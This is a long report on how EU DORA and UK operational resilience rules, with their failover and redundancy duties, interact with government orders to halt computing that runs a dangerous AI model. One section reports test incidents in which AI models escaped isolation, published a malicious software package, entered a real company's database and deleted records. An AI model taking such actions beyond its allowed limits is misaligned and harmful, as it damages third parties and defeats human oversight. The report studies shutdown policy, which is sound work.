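# Operational resilience law and emergency orders to halt computing

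## What operational resilience rules protect, and what an order to halt computing would stop

Operational resilience is the ability of a firm or a whole sector to keep delivering important services through disruption. Operational resilience rules impose continuity duties, which are legal obligations to keep a service running or to restore it within a set time. Firms usually meet these duties with redundancy, meaning spare capacity that can take over when the main system fails.

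A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop specified computing. Governments have begun to discuss such orders as a last defence against a dangerous AI system. Regulators wrote continuity duties to make banks recover quickly from software faults and cyber-attacks. But a bank's payment system and an AI model can run in the same building, on machines from the same company. Equipment set up to restart after a failure may also restart after a halt order.

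### From preventing failures to planning for them

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators focused mainly on firms' finances. Banks had held too little capital, so the reforms made them hold more. Lawmakers often treated computer failure the same way, by requiring firms to set capital aside against it, as the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) describes. Capital covers losses after an outage, but it does not get wages paid on the day of the outage.

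In April 2018, TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its customers' data from computers owned by its former parent, Lloyds Banking Group, to a new platform, largely in a single step. The new platform had two duplicate data centres, both live at once, so that key systems would keep running if either site failed. TSB had planned to test the two together. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), only weeks before the move it accepted its supplier's proposal to test just one. Staff made this decision informally, kept no record of it and did not escalate it. After the move, configuration errors across the two sites caused customer sessions to fail in the mobile app and in internet banking. TSB could not realistically return to the old platform.

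The spare data centre, meant to prevent outages, contributed to the failure. The untested pair was one fault among many, and the regulators also criticised the bank's planning and its oversight of suppliers. TSB did not get back to normal until December 2018. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and the regulators fined it £48.65 million, as the Bank of England announced.

In July 2018 the Bank of England and its fellow regulators published a discussion paper, *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience*. TSB was only part of the reason for the change of mind, since the Bank had set out a framework for cyber resilience a year earlier. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee cited TSB, along with an outage at the card network Visa, as a sign that operational risk went beyond cyber-attacks. The paper asked boards to assume that individual systems will fail and to plan for the service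 to continue anyway. The authorities argued that nobody can prevent every failure, and that firms often discover what a service depends on only when something breaks. They therefore cared less about whether a given server stays up than about whether a customer can still make a payment. Each firm would set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that it could accept, and test itself against severe but plausible scenarios.

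The authorities wanted continuity "regardless of the cause of disruption". Read literally, that includes a government order to shut down computers, although nothing in the paper suggests that anyone had one in mind. The Financial Policy Committee also accepted that firms would miss its tolerances in the most extreme circumstances, because building for those would make financial services inefficient. So the British regulators did not treat continuity as absolute in their early plans, which preceded their binding framework of 2021.

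The EU made the same change through legislation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)595* (2020) lists four options: leaving the existing patchwork of rules alone, raising capital buffers, writing a dedicated act with oversight of the most important technology suppliers, or writing that act and also creating a new authority to supervise those suppliers. The Commission chose the dedicated act without the new authority. It worried about contagion as much as about a single bank failing. The EU has roughly 22,000 financial firms, and legislators feared that a cyber incident at any one of them could spread to the rest. The EU adopted the resulting law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, in December 2022.

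### A payment system in two regions

A cloud company rents out computing from its data centres. It groups the data centres into availability zones, which are isolated from one another, and groups the zones into cloud regions, each of which it operates as a unit. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has 39 regions. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that each region has at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other.

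A bank might run its payment system in region A and keep a spare in region B, several hundred kilometres away. This is called geo-redundancy, and the distance makes it unlikely that one local event will disable both sites. Servers in region A accept each payment instruction, check the balance and write the result to a database, which sends a copy of every entry to a second database in region B. A monitoring service sends test requests to region A. If region A stops responding, the second database becomes the main one, the servers in region B start up or expand, and the network directs customers there. This switch is called failover. According to AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud*, one of its databases can make the change in less than a minute, and engineers can set it to do so automatically.

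The bank's recovery time objective is the longest time it plans to take to restore payments after they stop. If the bank has chosen 15 minutes, a one-minute database switch is well within that limit. Its recovery point objective is the limit on how much recent data it may lose. If the bank handles 200 payments a second and the copy in region B lags by one second, a sudden loss of region A could leave about 200 payments missing from the records in region B.

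How much the bank keeps running in region B depends on cost. AWS distinguishes four arrangements, which differ considerably in what happens when region A goes offline.

| Arrangement | What region B holds | What follows when region A stops |
|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Copies of data and configuration | Staff or scripts rebuild the system, then load the data |
| Pilot light | A live database copy; application servers switched off | The servers must start and expand before payments resume |
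| Warm standby | A small working copy of the whole system | Payments can continue at once, at reduced capacity |
| Active/active | A full system that already serves customers | Traffic moves away from region A; recovery time can approach zero |

A health check detects that region A has stopped responding but not why, so the software cannot distinguish a fire from a minister's order. If the system is active/active, an order that stops only region A may interrupt very little.

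A cheaper plan is to keep the spare in another zone of the same region. Iranian drone strikes defeated such plans in March 2026. They took out two of the three zones in AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates and impaired one zone in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A bank that had paired those two regions would have had damage in both. Chan described the disruption as localised compared with earlier software faults that had spread worldwide. AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions. That is the normal remedy for a lost site, but a halt order has to prevent it for the computing it targets.

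### Who owes the duty and who receives the order

Let the same bank use an AI model to screen payments for fraud. Six parties now matter.

The bank owes the continuity duty, and renting the machines does not transfer it. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cloud Report* states that the financial firm stays ultimately responsible for its own resilience, whatever the contract provides. The cloud company runs the hardware, and the bank usually configures what it runs on that hardware. The data centre owner provides the building, power and cooling. The owner and the cloud company are often the same firm, but a landlord may also let one building to several firms. The AI developer trains the model and may run it on its own machines, on rented ones, or through cloud companies that resell access.

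On the public side stand the financial supervisor, who enforces the continuity duty and can fine the bank, as happened to TSB, and the minister, who answers for national security and would issue the halt order. (In some countries another authority would take the minister's place.)

The order and the duty therefore tend to fall on different parties. A minister who wants machines shut down will address the order to the cloud company, the data centre owner or the AI developer. The bank experiences the order as a supplier outage, possibly unexplained, while its supervisor asks when payments will resume. Public clouds make this harder to foresee because many customers share the same servers. The minister may have no list of those customers, and the bank has no reason to know that another customer on its servers is running a dangerous model.

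### Three scopes of halt order

A *model halt* stops one AI model wherever it runs. Our bank would lose its fraud screening but keep its payment system, if that system can work without the model or with an older method in its place. This scope disrupts bystanders least, but it is hard to carry out. The order must reach every running copy, in both regions and at every company that hosts the model, and then the stored files from which an operator could restart it. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, nobody has a complete list of copies.

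A *hardware halt* stops all AI hardware at named operators, mainly the specialised chips that run large models. Ordinary servers continue, so the bank's ledger keeps running, but every model on those chips stops, including those nobody suspects of being dangerous. Officials can order the halt without knowing which model is dangerous or where its copies are. However, a dangerous model will keep running if it has a copy at an operator the order does not name.

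A *site halt* stops a whole data centre, so the bank's payment system and every other tenant's computing go down with the model. For example, the facilities damaged in the March 2026 strikes served businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). A site halt is simple to describe, and it is simple to verify because somebody can check from outside whether the power is off. But it may be the weakest of the three against a model whose operator has spare capacity elsewhere, because the operator can move the model there. The tenants without a second region suffer most.

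### Why governments discuss halting AI

The case for such orders rested largely on forecasts until 2026, when several AI models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

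In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were biased in their reasoning towards believing their surroundings were simulated, and that they acted recklessly.

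Other developers and testers had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

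These incidents were serious, but they are fairly weak evidence that stopping them required a minister's order. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a single copy of a model was pursuing its assigned task and did not try to hide or coordinate with other copies. Anthropic could presumably have ended any of them by stopping the test, but it did not know that anything was wrong. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the company found one incident from January only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A power to halt computing would not help an official who was equally unaware of the problem. Stopping Mythos 5 also would not have removed its package from the machines that had already installed it.

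The argument for a halt power concerns a future model that its developer cannot or will not stop. The UK's proposed last-resort clause would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Its supporters point to autonomous cyber-attacks and AI that escapes human oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

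### The question

Does the law forbid the halt, punish those who obey it, or only produce systems that are hard to stop?

The law would forbid a halt if a continuity duty overrode the power behind the order. A court would then strike the order down, or a firm could lawfully refuse it, and only a change in the law by the legislature could fix this. Punishment for obedience is a separate problem, which can arise when the order is valid but the duty stays in force. The cloud company could switch off its machines as ordered, the bank could miss its recovery deadline as a result, and the supervisor could penalise the bank for an outage it had no lawful way to prevent. An exemption or a clear defence would solve this.

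The difficulty may also be physical, even where no rules conflict. To meet their continuity duties, firms have set up capacity in second regions, automated failover and rehearsed restarts. Computing that everyone agrees should stop may therefore start again elsewhere. A legal exemption won't prevent this; someone has to find the copies and disable the failover. A single order can create both legal and physical problems. For example, halting a site in region A might be entirely lawful, but expose a bank with no second region to a fine and leave the targeted model running in region B.

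## Working out what the EU Digital Operational Resilience Act requires

If our bank is in the EU, its continuity duty comes mainly from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). As an EU regulation, DORA binds firms without national legislation, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. Its articles require some of the measures banks take to stay online, while other measures are only common ways of meeting those requirements. The difference matters to anyone drafting a halt order, because a bank can change a common practice on its own, but a conflict with an article has to be resolved legally.

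### Which text to read

The Digital Operational Resilience Act sets duties in fairly general terms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) supplies the details on plans, tests and recovery times. The Commission adopted it under a power in the act, and it is equally binding. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, marks the regulation as changed, and the consolidated version has the same date as the original publication, 25 June 2024. This suggests a correction rather than a change of policy, but an order should still cite the consolidated version.

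On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the act in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The changes are administrative. Financial firms would report serious incidents through a single EU entry point that also serves other digital laws, and their continuity duties would stay the same. A marked-up copy of the act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke shows no changes to its scope or definitions. EUR-Lex lists no amendment to the act, so the proposal has apparently not taken effect. If a halt order caused an outage, the Omnibus would change little except where the bank reports it.

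### Who is in scope, and for which functions

Article 2 lists 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, payment institutions, insurers, stock exchanges and crypto-asset companies. It excludes some small ones, such as pension institutions whose schemes have no more than 15 members in total. Firms apply the rules in proportion to their size and risk. A few kinds of smaller firm follow a simplified framework under Article 16, but they must still have continuity plans that cover at least backup and restoration.

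The act covers technology suppliers, which come last on its list, but it does not count them as "financial entities", and the continuity duties apply only to financial entities. So the act does not itself require a cloud company or an AI developer to keep a spare data centre. It affects them through their contracts with financial firms and, for a small number of suppliers, through direct oversight. Lawmakers left out the operators of payment systems, but the act covers the banks that send payments through those systems.

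An AI model that a bank uses over the internet almost certainly counts as a technology service. The Act's definition covers any digital or data service provided on an ongoing basis through information and communication technology (ICT) systems. It does not mention AI, so this is an inference.

The strictest duties apply to critical or important functions. A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial services law. Our bank's payment system clearly qualifies, but its fraud screening is a less clear case. The bank might process payments without screening for an hour and lose very little money, but if financial law obliges it to monitor transactions, losing the fraud model could put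 it in breach. Even a model halt, the narrowest kind of order, could therefore stop a critical or important function.

Under Article 8, the firm itself must identify, classify and document every business function that ICT supports, map the critical equipment and the links between systems, and review the classification at least once a year. Article 28 also requires the firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, marking those that support critical or important functions. The supervisor can demand the whole register. Article 30 requires each contract to name the regions or countries where the supplier provides the service and processes the data.

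These registers partly make up for the minister's lack of a customer list. Financial supervisors could use them to find out which banks rent from a given cloud company and roughly where. The locations would be imprecise, since a contract can specify a country without specifying a building, and the list would be incomplete, since the registers cover only financial customers.

### Plans and spare capacity

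Article 11 requires a continuity policy, backed by plans and procedures "aiming to" ensure the continuity of critical or important functions. The phrase "aiming to" makes this mainly a duty to prepare, so a bank with sound plans that still suffers an outage has not obviously broken the article. A supervisor could reply that a long outage shows the plans were inadequate, and would often be right.

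The bank must also carry out a business impact analysis, which estimates what a severe disruption would do to it. It must design and use its systems in line with that analysis, including adequate redundancy for all critical components. Article 12 requires restoration procedures and backup systems that the bank can activate. When the bank restores data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the ones that failed.

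A single sentence of Article 12 requires most firms, including banks, to maintain redundant capacity "adequate to ensure business needs". Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, only have to assess whether they need such capacity.

Several things that engineers regard as normal are missing from these articles:

- **A distant second site for a bank.** The text sets no distance. However, a bank must plan for the total failure of a data centre, for natural disasters and for widespread power cuts, and it could hardly do so with one building. Geo-redundancy is therefore a strong inference. How far is far enough remains open, and a bank could once have argued that two zones in one cloud region were sufficient. The drone strikes of March 2026 make that argument harder.
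- **Automatic failover.** The bank needs a backup that it can activate, and a person may do the activating. A bank that promises itself recovery in 15 minutes will probably automate the switch, but it chose the 15 minutes.
- **A second cloud company.** Article 6 provides that firms "may" adopt a strategy of using several suppliers.

If a minister orders a bank to turn off automatic failover for one system, the order does not, on its face, require the bank to breach the act, as long as staff can still switch over by hand in time.

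### Recovery times

Banks set their own recovery time and recovery point objectives. Under Article 12, they must consider whether the function is critical or important and how an outage would affect the market. The objectives must also ensure that the bank meets its agreed service levels "in extreme scenarios". This is stricter than the early British approach, which tolerated misses in such scenarios. But the Article 12 requirement governs how a bank chooses its objectives, and does not make every missed objective a breach.

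Fixed limits apply to the firms that run the shared infrastructure of financial markets, including central securities depositories, central counterparties, and trading venues such as stock exchanges. A central securities depository keeps the records of who owns shares and bonds and transfers them after a trade. A central counterparty stands between buyer and seller, so that each is protected if the other defaults. Read together, the act and the European Commission's standards require both depositories and counterparties to have a second site and meet a time limit.

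| Type of firm | Spare capacity | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and most other firms | Adequate for business needs; no set distance | The firm sets its own |
| Microenterprises | Must assess whether they need any | The firm sets its own |
| Central securities depositories | A second processing site, far enough away to escape an event at the main one | At most 2 hours for critical or important functions |
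| Central counterparties | A second processing site with a distinct geographical risk profile, able to run critical or important functions identically | At most 2 hours for critical functions |
| Trading venues | Adequate for business needs; no set distance | Within or close to 2 hours, with data loss close to zero |

A depository may run its second site at a reduced level if that is enough for its critical operations. A central counterparty may not, and it must also consider a third site if the risks to the first two are too similar.

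The firm's continuity policy has to contain most of these limits, so they too are duties to prepare. The exception is that a central counterparty must complete its end-of-day procedures and payments on the required day and time "in all circumstances", which is the strictest wording in the two regulations. A halt order that stops one of its sites need not cause a breach, because the other site is there to take over. An order that stops both sites would leave the counterparty unable to comply, and the sentence that sets this duty does not excuse it.

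### Tests and scenarios

Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. Firms other than microenterprises must include cyber-attacks and a switchover from the main systems to the spare ones in these tests. An EU bank that tested only one of its two data centres, as TSB did, would find that hard to defend under these rules.

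The European Commission's standards add that the scenarios must be severe but plausible and must challenge the assumptions behind the plans. The test has to cover suppliers' services. It must also check that critical or important functions can run on the spare systems for "a sufficient period of time" and that the firm can return to normal. Nobody has defined how long is sufficient, so running in region B for a weekend may satisfy a supervisor, even though a halt could last for weeks. The firm then has to document any weaknesses, fix them and report them to its board.

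Recovery plans must take nine groups of scenarios into account:

1. cyber-attacks, and switchovers to spare systems;
2. an unacceptable drop in the quality of a critical or important function, including one that follows a supplier's insolvency or other failure;
3. partial or total failure of premises, including data centres;
4. substantial failure of ICT equipment or communications;
5. the absence of too many staff, or of key staff;
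6. climate-related events, natural disasters, pandemics and physical attacks;
7. insider attacks;
8. political and social instability, including in the supplier's country or where the data sits;
9. widespread power outages.

A government order to stop computing is not among them. For the bank, however, a site halt is much like a data centre failure, and an order against its supplier is like a supplier failure, so existing plans already cover part of the problem. The bank would rightly restart its payments in region B. But if the order targets the fraud model, the usual plan would restart the model too, which would defeat the order.

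The standards require each recovery plan to specify the conditions that activate or deactivate it, "and any exceptions". A bank could already add a halt order as an exception without a change in the law, but it is not obliged to.

### Suppliers and exit plans

Under Article 28, a financial firm stays fully responsible for its legal obligations even when a supplier runs its computer systems. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that EU supervisors attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties in their first annual report under the act.

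Before a firm signs a contract for a critical or important function, Article 29 requires it to consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other such functions. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The article doesn't ban or cap reliance on one supplier. After making this assessment, a bank may put its payments and its fraud model with the same cloud company, and a single halt order could then affect both.

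Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit strategy for services that support critical or important functions, and the strategy must cover the possible failure of the supplier. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, falling out of compliance or harming the service its clients receive. The exit plan must name alternatives, and the firm must test it sufficiently. Article 28's wording is firmer than the "aiming to" of Article 11. Taken literally, it would require a bank to be able to lose an AI model overnight without any client noticing, which may be impossible if no other model performs as well. A bank's best option is probably to keep an older fraud-screening method in working order.

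The articles are written for an orderly departure from a supplier. Article 30 requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves elsewhere. A supplier that has just received a halt order cannot keep providing it. British regulators use the term "stressed exit" for leaving a supplier abruptly because it has failed or can no longer lawfully provide the service. The EU act has no separate term for this, but it requires contingency measures in case the supplier fails.

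The contract must also require the supplier to have contingency plans and test them, which is why a cloud company owes a bank redundancy. The act itself places no continuity duty on the cloud company, so a halt order served on it would conflict with its contracts rather than with the act.

### Penalties for financial firms

Articles 50 to 52 of the act leave penalties to the member states and set no maximum fine for a bank. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and states may use criminal law. National supervisors must at least have the power to order a firm to stop a breach, to take any measure, including a financial one, that keeps the firm in compliance, and to name the firm publicly. National law may extend the measures to board members and others responsible for the breach. A bank that operates in several countries therefore needs to consult each country's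 law, as well as the act, to learn what penalties it could face.

Suppose that a minister halts region A and our bank takes six hours to restore payments, when its own objective is 15 minutes. The supervisor would first have to identify a breach. Missing the objective is weak evidence of one if the bank had adequate redundant capacity and had tested the switch that year. If the bank had no usable spare capacity, it was already in breach before the order.

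The supervisor must then consider, among other things, whether the breach was intentional or negligent and how much responsibility the bank bears for it. Both factors help a bank that was obeying a binding order, or whose supplier was, but they do not exempt it from penalties. The penalty articles do not mention compliance with another authority's order as a defence, and the supervisor must also consider losses to third parties, which could be large after a six-hour outage. The bank is entitled to a reasoned decision and an appeal.

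### Provisions that favour stopping

The act contains duties to disconnect systems as well as duties to keep them online. The broadest is in Article 9, which requires financial firms to design network connections that can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to prevent contagion. The same article mentions automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyber-attack. The European Commission's standards require measures to isolate parts of a network temporarily, and a record of every network connection and data flow. They also require a separate network for administering equipment, which should let staff control machines whose ordinary connections are down.

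Under the Act, an EU bank should already have something close to a disconnect switch and a map of what it disconnects. If an AI model misbehaves inside the bank's systems, staff can cut it off from the payment ledger while the ledger keeps running. But the disconnected model may also keep running on its chips. The duty binds only financial firms, so it doesn't prepare cloud companies or AI developers for a halt. It also covers only how systems are designed and gives no minister the authority to order a disconnection.

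Two further provisions limit how a firm may recover. Article 11 requires the firm to activate containment measures without delay and prevent further damage. Under Article 12, activating a backup must not jeopardise the security of the network or the integrity of the data. If a dangerous model has tampered with the software in region A, copying that software to region B and starting it would breach Article 12, however short the bank's recovery time objective. The act therefore already prohibits careless failover, but only where the firm's own security is threatened. It does not cover a model that endangers other people while leaving the bank's systems intact.

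### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Three European Supervisory Authorities coordinate financial supervision in the EU, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Together they can designate a supplier as a critical ICT third-party service provider, the EU's version of what this report calls a critical third party. They assess how a large failure at the supplier would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. The law firm HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* says the authorities gathered the data from the registers of contracts that financial firms keep.

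The authorities named 19 companies in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP and several consultancies and telecoms companies. It also includes Equinix and InterXion, which run data centres. The cloud company, the data centre owner and the bank in our example can therefore all come under some form of EU financial supervision. The fourth private party, the AI developer, is outside it for now.

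Each critical supplier has a Lead Overseer, which is one of the three authorities. The Lead Overseer can demand information, carry out investigations and enter premises. It can also seal premises for as long as an inspection requires. Sealing is meant to protect evidence, and using it to switch off a data centre would be a stretch.

The Lead Overseer can also issue recommendations, for example on security measures or subcontracting. A supplier that withholds information, resists an inspection or fails to report on its remedies faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, the penalty could reach €2 million a day and about €364 million over six months, which is half a per cent of annual turnover. A supplier that rejects a recommendation faces no such penalty. Suppliers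 have 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain their refusal, and if the explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer discloses this publicly.

Regulators have even less power outside the EU. They can inspect a supplier abroad only if it consents and the foreign authority does not object. Financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. There is more reason to doubt that regulators could enforce a halt to computing, because a subsidiary may sign the contracts while engineers in another country control the machines.

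### Making firms stop using a supplier

The act's closest approach to a halt order is in Article 42. As a last resort, a national financial supervisor can make financial firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, in part or completely, until the supplier has dealt with the risks. Where necessary the supervisor can make them end the contract. The route to that decision is long:

1. Before the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation, the supplier gets 30 days to describe how it would affect customers outside finance.
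2. After the recommendation, the supplier has 60 days to accept it or to explain its refusal.
3. The national supervisor informs financial firms of the risk. If a firm fails to address it, the supervisor warns the firm that a decision may follow within 60 days.
4. The supervisor weighs the gravity of the problem against the danger that suspension poses to the firm's own continuity, and then decides.
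5. The firm gets the time it needs to adjust its contracts and carry out its exit plan.

If each period runs its full length, 150 days pass before the decision, and the transition adds more time. This is far too slow for an emergency. The order also does not bind the model's developer, so a minister could not use it to shut a model down. Even if every bank in the EU stopped using the model, the developer could keep it running for everyone else.

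Under Article 50, national supervisors must be able to require the temporary or permanent end of any practice they consider contrary to the act. If our bank ran its fraud model with serious security weaknesses, the supervisor could make it stop more quickly this way, without the steps in Article 42. But the supervisor would have to identify a breach of the act, and in practice the order would cover the bank's use of the model, not the developer's own computing.

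Article 42 lets supervisors take away a service on which critical or important functions depend, which shows that lawmakers did not treat continuity as absolute. This counts against a firm's claim that the act forbids it ever to stop such a service.

The same firm might answer that Article 42 supports its case, because lawmakers provided for warnings and transition time, and an abrupt halt with neither would bypass those safeguards. Article 33 seems to help this argument. Once the Lead Overseer has adopted its yearly plan for a critical supplier, "competent authorities" may take measures concerning that supplier only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. But those authorities are the financial supervisors named in the act, not a minister responsible for national security, and Article 1 leaves the member states' responsibility for national security untouched. The restriction would apply to a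 national bank supervisor who tried to act alone against a cloud company, but it is a poor basis for refusing a minister's order.

### Whether AI developers will join the list

The November 2025 list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do develop models, and the authorities consider a corporate group's services as a whole when they decide on designation, so some AI services already come from groups under oversight. A bank buys from a designated supplier if it uses Google's models through Google Cloud, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic.

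The authorities must update the list every year, and they appear likely to add AI developers. Officials indicated this at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, also reported that supervisors expect to oversee AI companies directly under the act. Their concern about such suppliers extends beyond AI. The European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026) lists external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main weaknesses of the EU financial system.

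Designation would help a government that may one day need to halt a model. The Lead Overseer could demand the developer's contracts, continuity plans and details of where it runs its services. A developer from outside the EU would need an EU subsidiary, on which officials could serve an order. But the Lead Overseer also assesses whether a critical supplier can maintain high standards of availability "at all times". That gives the developer good reason to run its models in more regions and make them restart faster, and a halt order would then have to cover more copies.

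## Working out what UK rules require of financial firms and their critical suppliers

The UK left the EU before the Digital Operational Resilience Act existed, and its regulators wrote different rules. A British bank decides how long a service could be down before the harm becomes intolerable, and it must be able to restore the service within that time, by any means it likes. UK regulators also state more plainly than EU lawmakers did when a firm should leave a service switched off. How much the UK rules hinder a halt order depends largely on those passages.

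### Two regulators and two sets of rules

A large UK bank answers to two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is responsible for customers and markets. The FCA's rules are in a chapter of its handbook, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, where an R after a paragraph number marks a binding rule and a G marks guidance. The PRA has its own rulebook and explains in supervisory statement SS1/21 how it expects firms to apply those rules.

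Both sets of rules took effect on 31 March 2022. Firms had to choose their important services and set a tolerance for each by that date. They then had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those tolerances, so the full duty now applies.

The FCA's chapter does not cover a firm with its registered office abroad, such as a French bank with a London branch. It applies without territorial limit to the firms it does cover, so a British bank that moves its servers to Ireland owes the same duty as before.

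### Choosing the services that count

An important business service is one whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten markets or firms. It must have an identifiable user outside the firm, so payroll does not count. The PRA expects a relatively short list, which the board approves and the firm reviews at least once a year. The FCA wants each distinct service listed separately. The factors it tells firms to consider include how vulnerable their clients are, whether clients could get the service elsewhere, and whether a disruption could breach a legal obligation.

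Our bank's payment service belongs on the list of important business services. Its fraud screening probably doesn't, because no customer buys it. But in a similar example from the PRA, a firm cannot execute a trade until its risk managers clear it, so the clearance is part of the trading service, and the people and systems behind it must be resilient. Likewise, if our bank releases a payment only after the AI model has passed it, screening is part of the payment service, and halting that model would disrupt an important business service.

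### Setting a tolerance in hours

The firm sets an impact tolerance, or limit on disruption, for each of these services. The limit must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. The PRA tells firms to assume the disruption has already happened and to ignore its cause, so a bank cannot allow itself more time after a government order than after a fire.

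The PRA suggests a method: imagine an outage of a certain length, judge the harm, and lengthen the outage until the harm becomes too great. Suppose our bank handles 200 payments a second on an ordinary day and 500 a second, or 1.8 million an hour, on the last Friday of the month, when many employers pay wages. The tolerance has to hold at peak times, so the bank uses the Friday. (The figures are invented.)

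- After one hour, 1.8 million payments are late, but the bank can still make them all that afternoon.
- After six hours, many wages will not arrive before the weekend, and customers without savings cannot buy food. The bank judges this harm intolerable and sets its FCA tolerance at six hours.
- After ten hours, business customers start moving their money to other banks, which threatens the bank itself. It sets its PRA tolerance at ten hours.

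The bank may concentrate on the shorter limit if it can show that it has also considered the PRA's objectives and tested with the longer limit in mind. The PRA gives the example of a firm that holds securities for investors and has limits of six and eight hours.

The bank then works backwards to a recovery time objective. Suppose its systems can process at most 4.5 million payments an hour, and 1.8 million arrive each hour. After a three-hour outage, 5.4 million payments are waiting. The queue then shrinks by 2.7 million an hour and takes two hours to clear. The whole disruption lasts five hours, so a recovery time objective of three hours is just short enough.

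Now suppose that a halt order has stopped region A, and that region B has half the capacity. Region B can process 2.25 million payments an hour, so the queue shrinks by only 450,000 an hour and takes 12 hours to clear, and the bank exceeds both tolerances. If failover had taken 15 minutes, only 450,000 payments would have been waiting, and region B would have cleared them in an hour.

The example shows why UK banks install fast failover even though neither regulator's rules mention it. SYSC 15A does not require a second site, a minimum distance, automatic switching or a second supplier. The PRA says only that a firm "might" specify capacity, recovery time objectives and recovery point objectives. In *PS21/3 Operational resilience*, the policy statement behind SYSC 15A, the FCA describes its approach as flexible enough for different business models.

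Under a halt order, this freedom lets a bank turn off automatic failover on an official's instruction without breaking any rule about failover, as it can under the EU act. But the bank can't defend a long outage by showing that it installed the required equipment, because the rules don't list any.

### Mapping and testing

For each important business service, a firm must document, in a map, the people, processes, technology, facilities and information needed to deliver it. The PRA expects firms to include what suppliers provide, but does not insist that suppliers draw up their own maps. The firm keeps its assessment records for at least six years and must show them to the FCA on request. An official could learn a good deal from these records about what a halt to computing would interrupt, but only firm by firm and with a regulator's help.

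The firm must then test whether it can stay within its tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The FCA tells firms to consider five:

1. corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data;
2. loss of facilities or key people;
3. loss of critical services from third parties;
4. disruption to other firms in the market;
5. loss or reduction of the technology behind the service.

The firm can make a scenario harsher by removing more resources or by removing a resource for longer. It may test on paper, by simulation or on live systems, as long as the test is unlikely to cause an outage. It must test regularly, but the FCA sets no fixed interval. The EU act, by contrast, requires a test at least once a year.

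After a test or a real disruption, including one caused by a halt order, the firm must work out what went wrong and make the necessary improvements. If an order stopped our bank's payments for eight hours, the bank would have to remedy the weakness, and a second order against the same supplier would probably interrupt payments less. That would help customers, but if the bank's remedy were another copy of the halted model at a different company, it would be bad for the minister because the model could keep running there.

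### When a firm may miss its tolerance

Under rule 15A.2.9R, a firm must ensure that it "can remain" within its tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. Because the duty is to be able to stay within the tolerance, a single overrun is evidence of a breach but not automatically a breach. The FCA expects firms to notify it of any failure to meet a tolerance. The PRA wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to fail, and it leaves boards to judge whether that failure is acceptable and to explain their reasoning to supervisors.

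Neither regulator makes an exception when a public authority causes a firm to exceed its impact tolerance. The PRA holds the bank responsible even when its supplier is at fault, and it is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse. But it acknowledges that rapid technological change may temporarily prevent a firm from meeting a tolerance.

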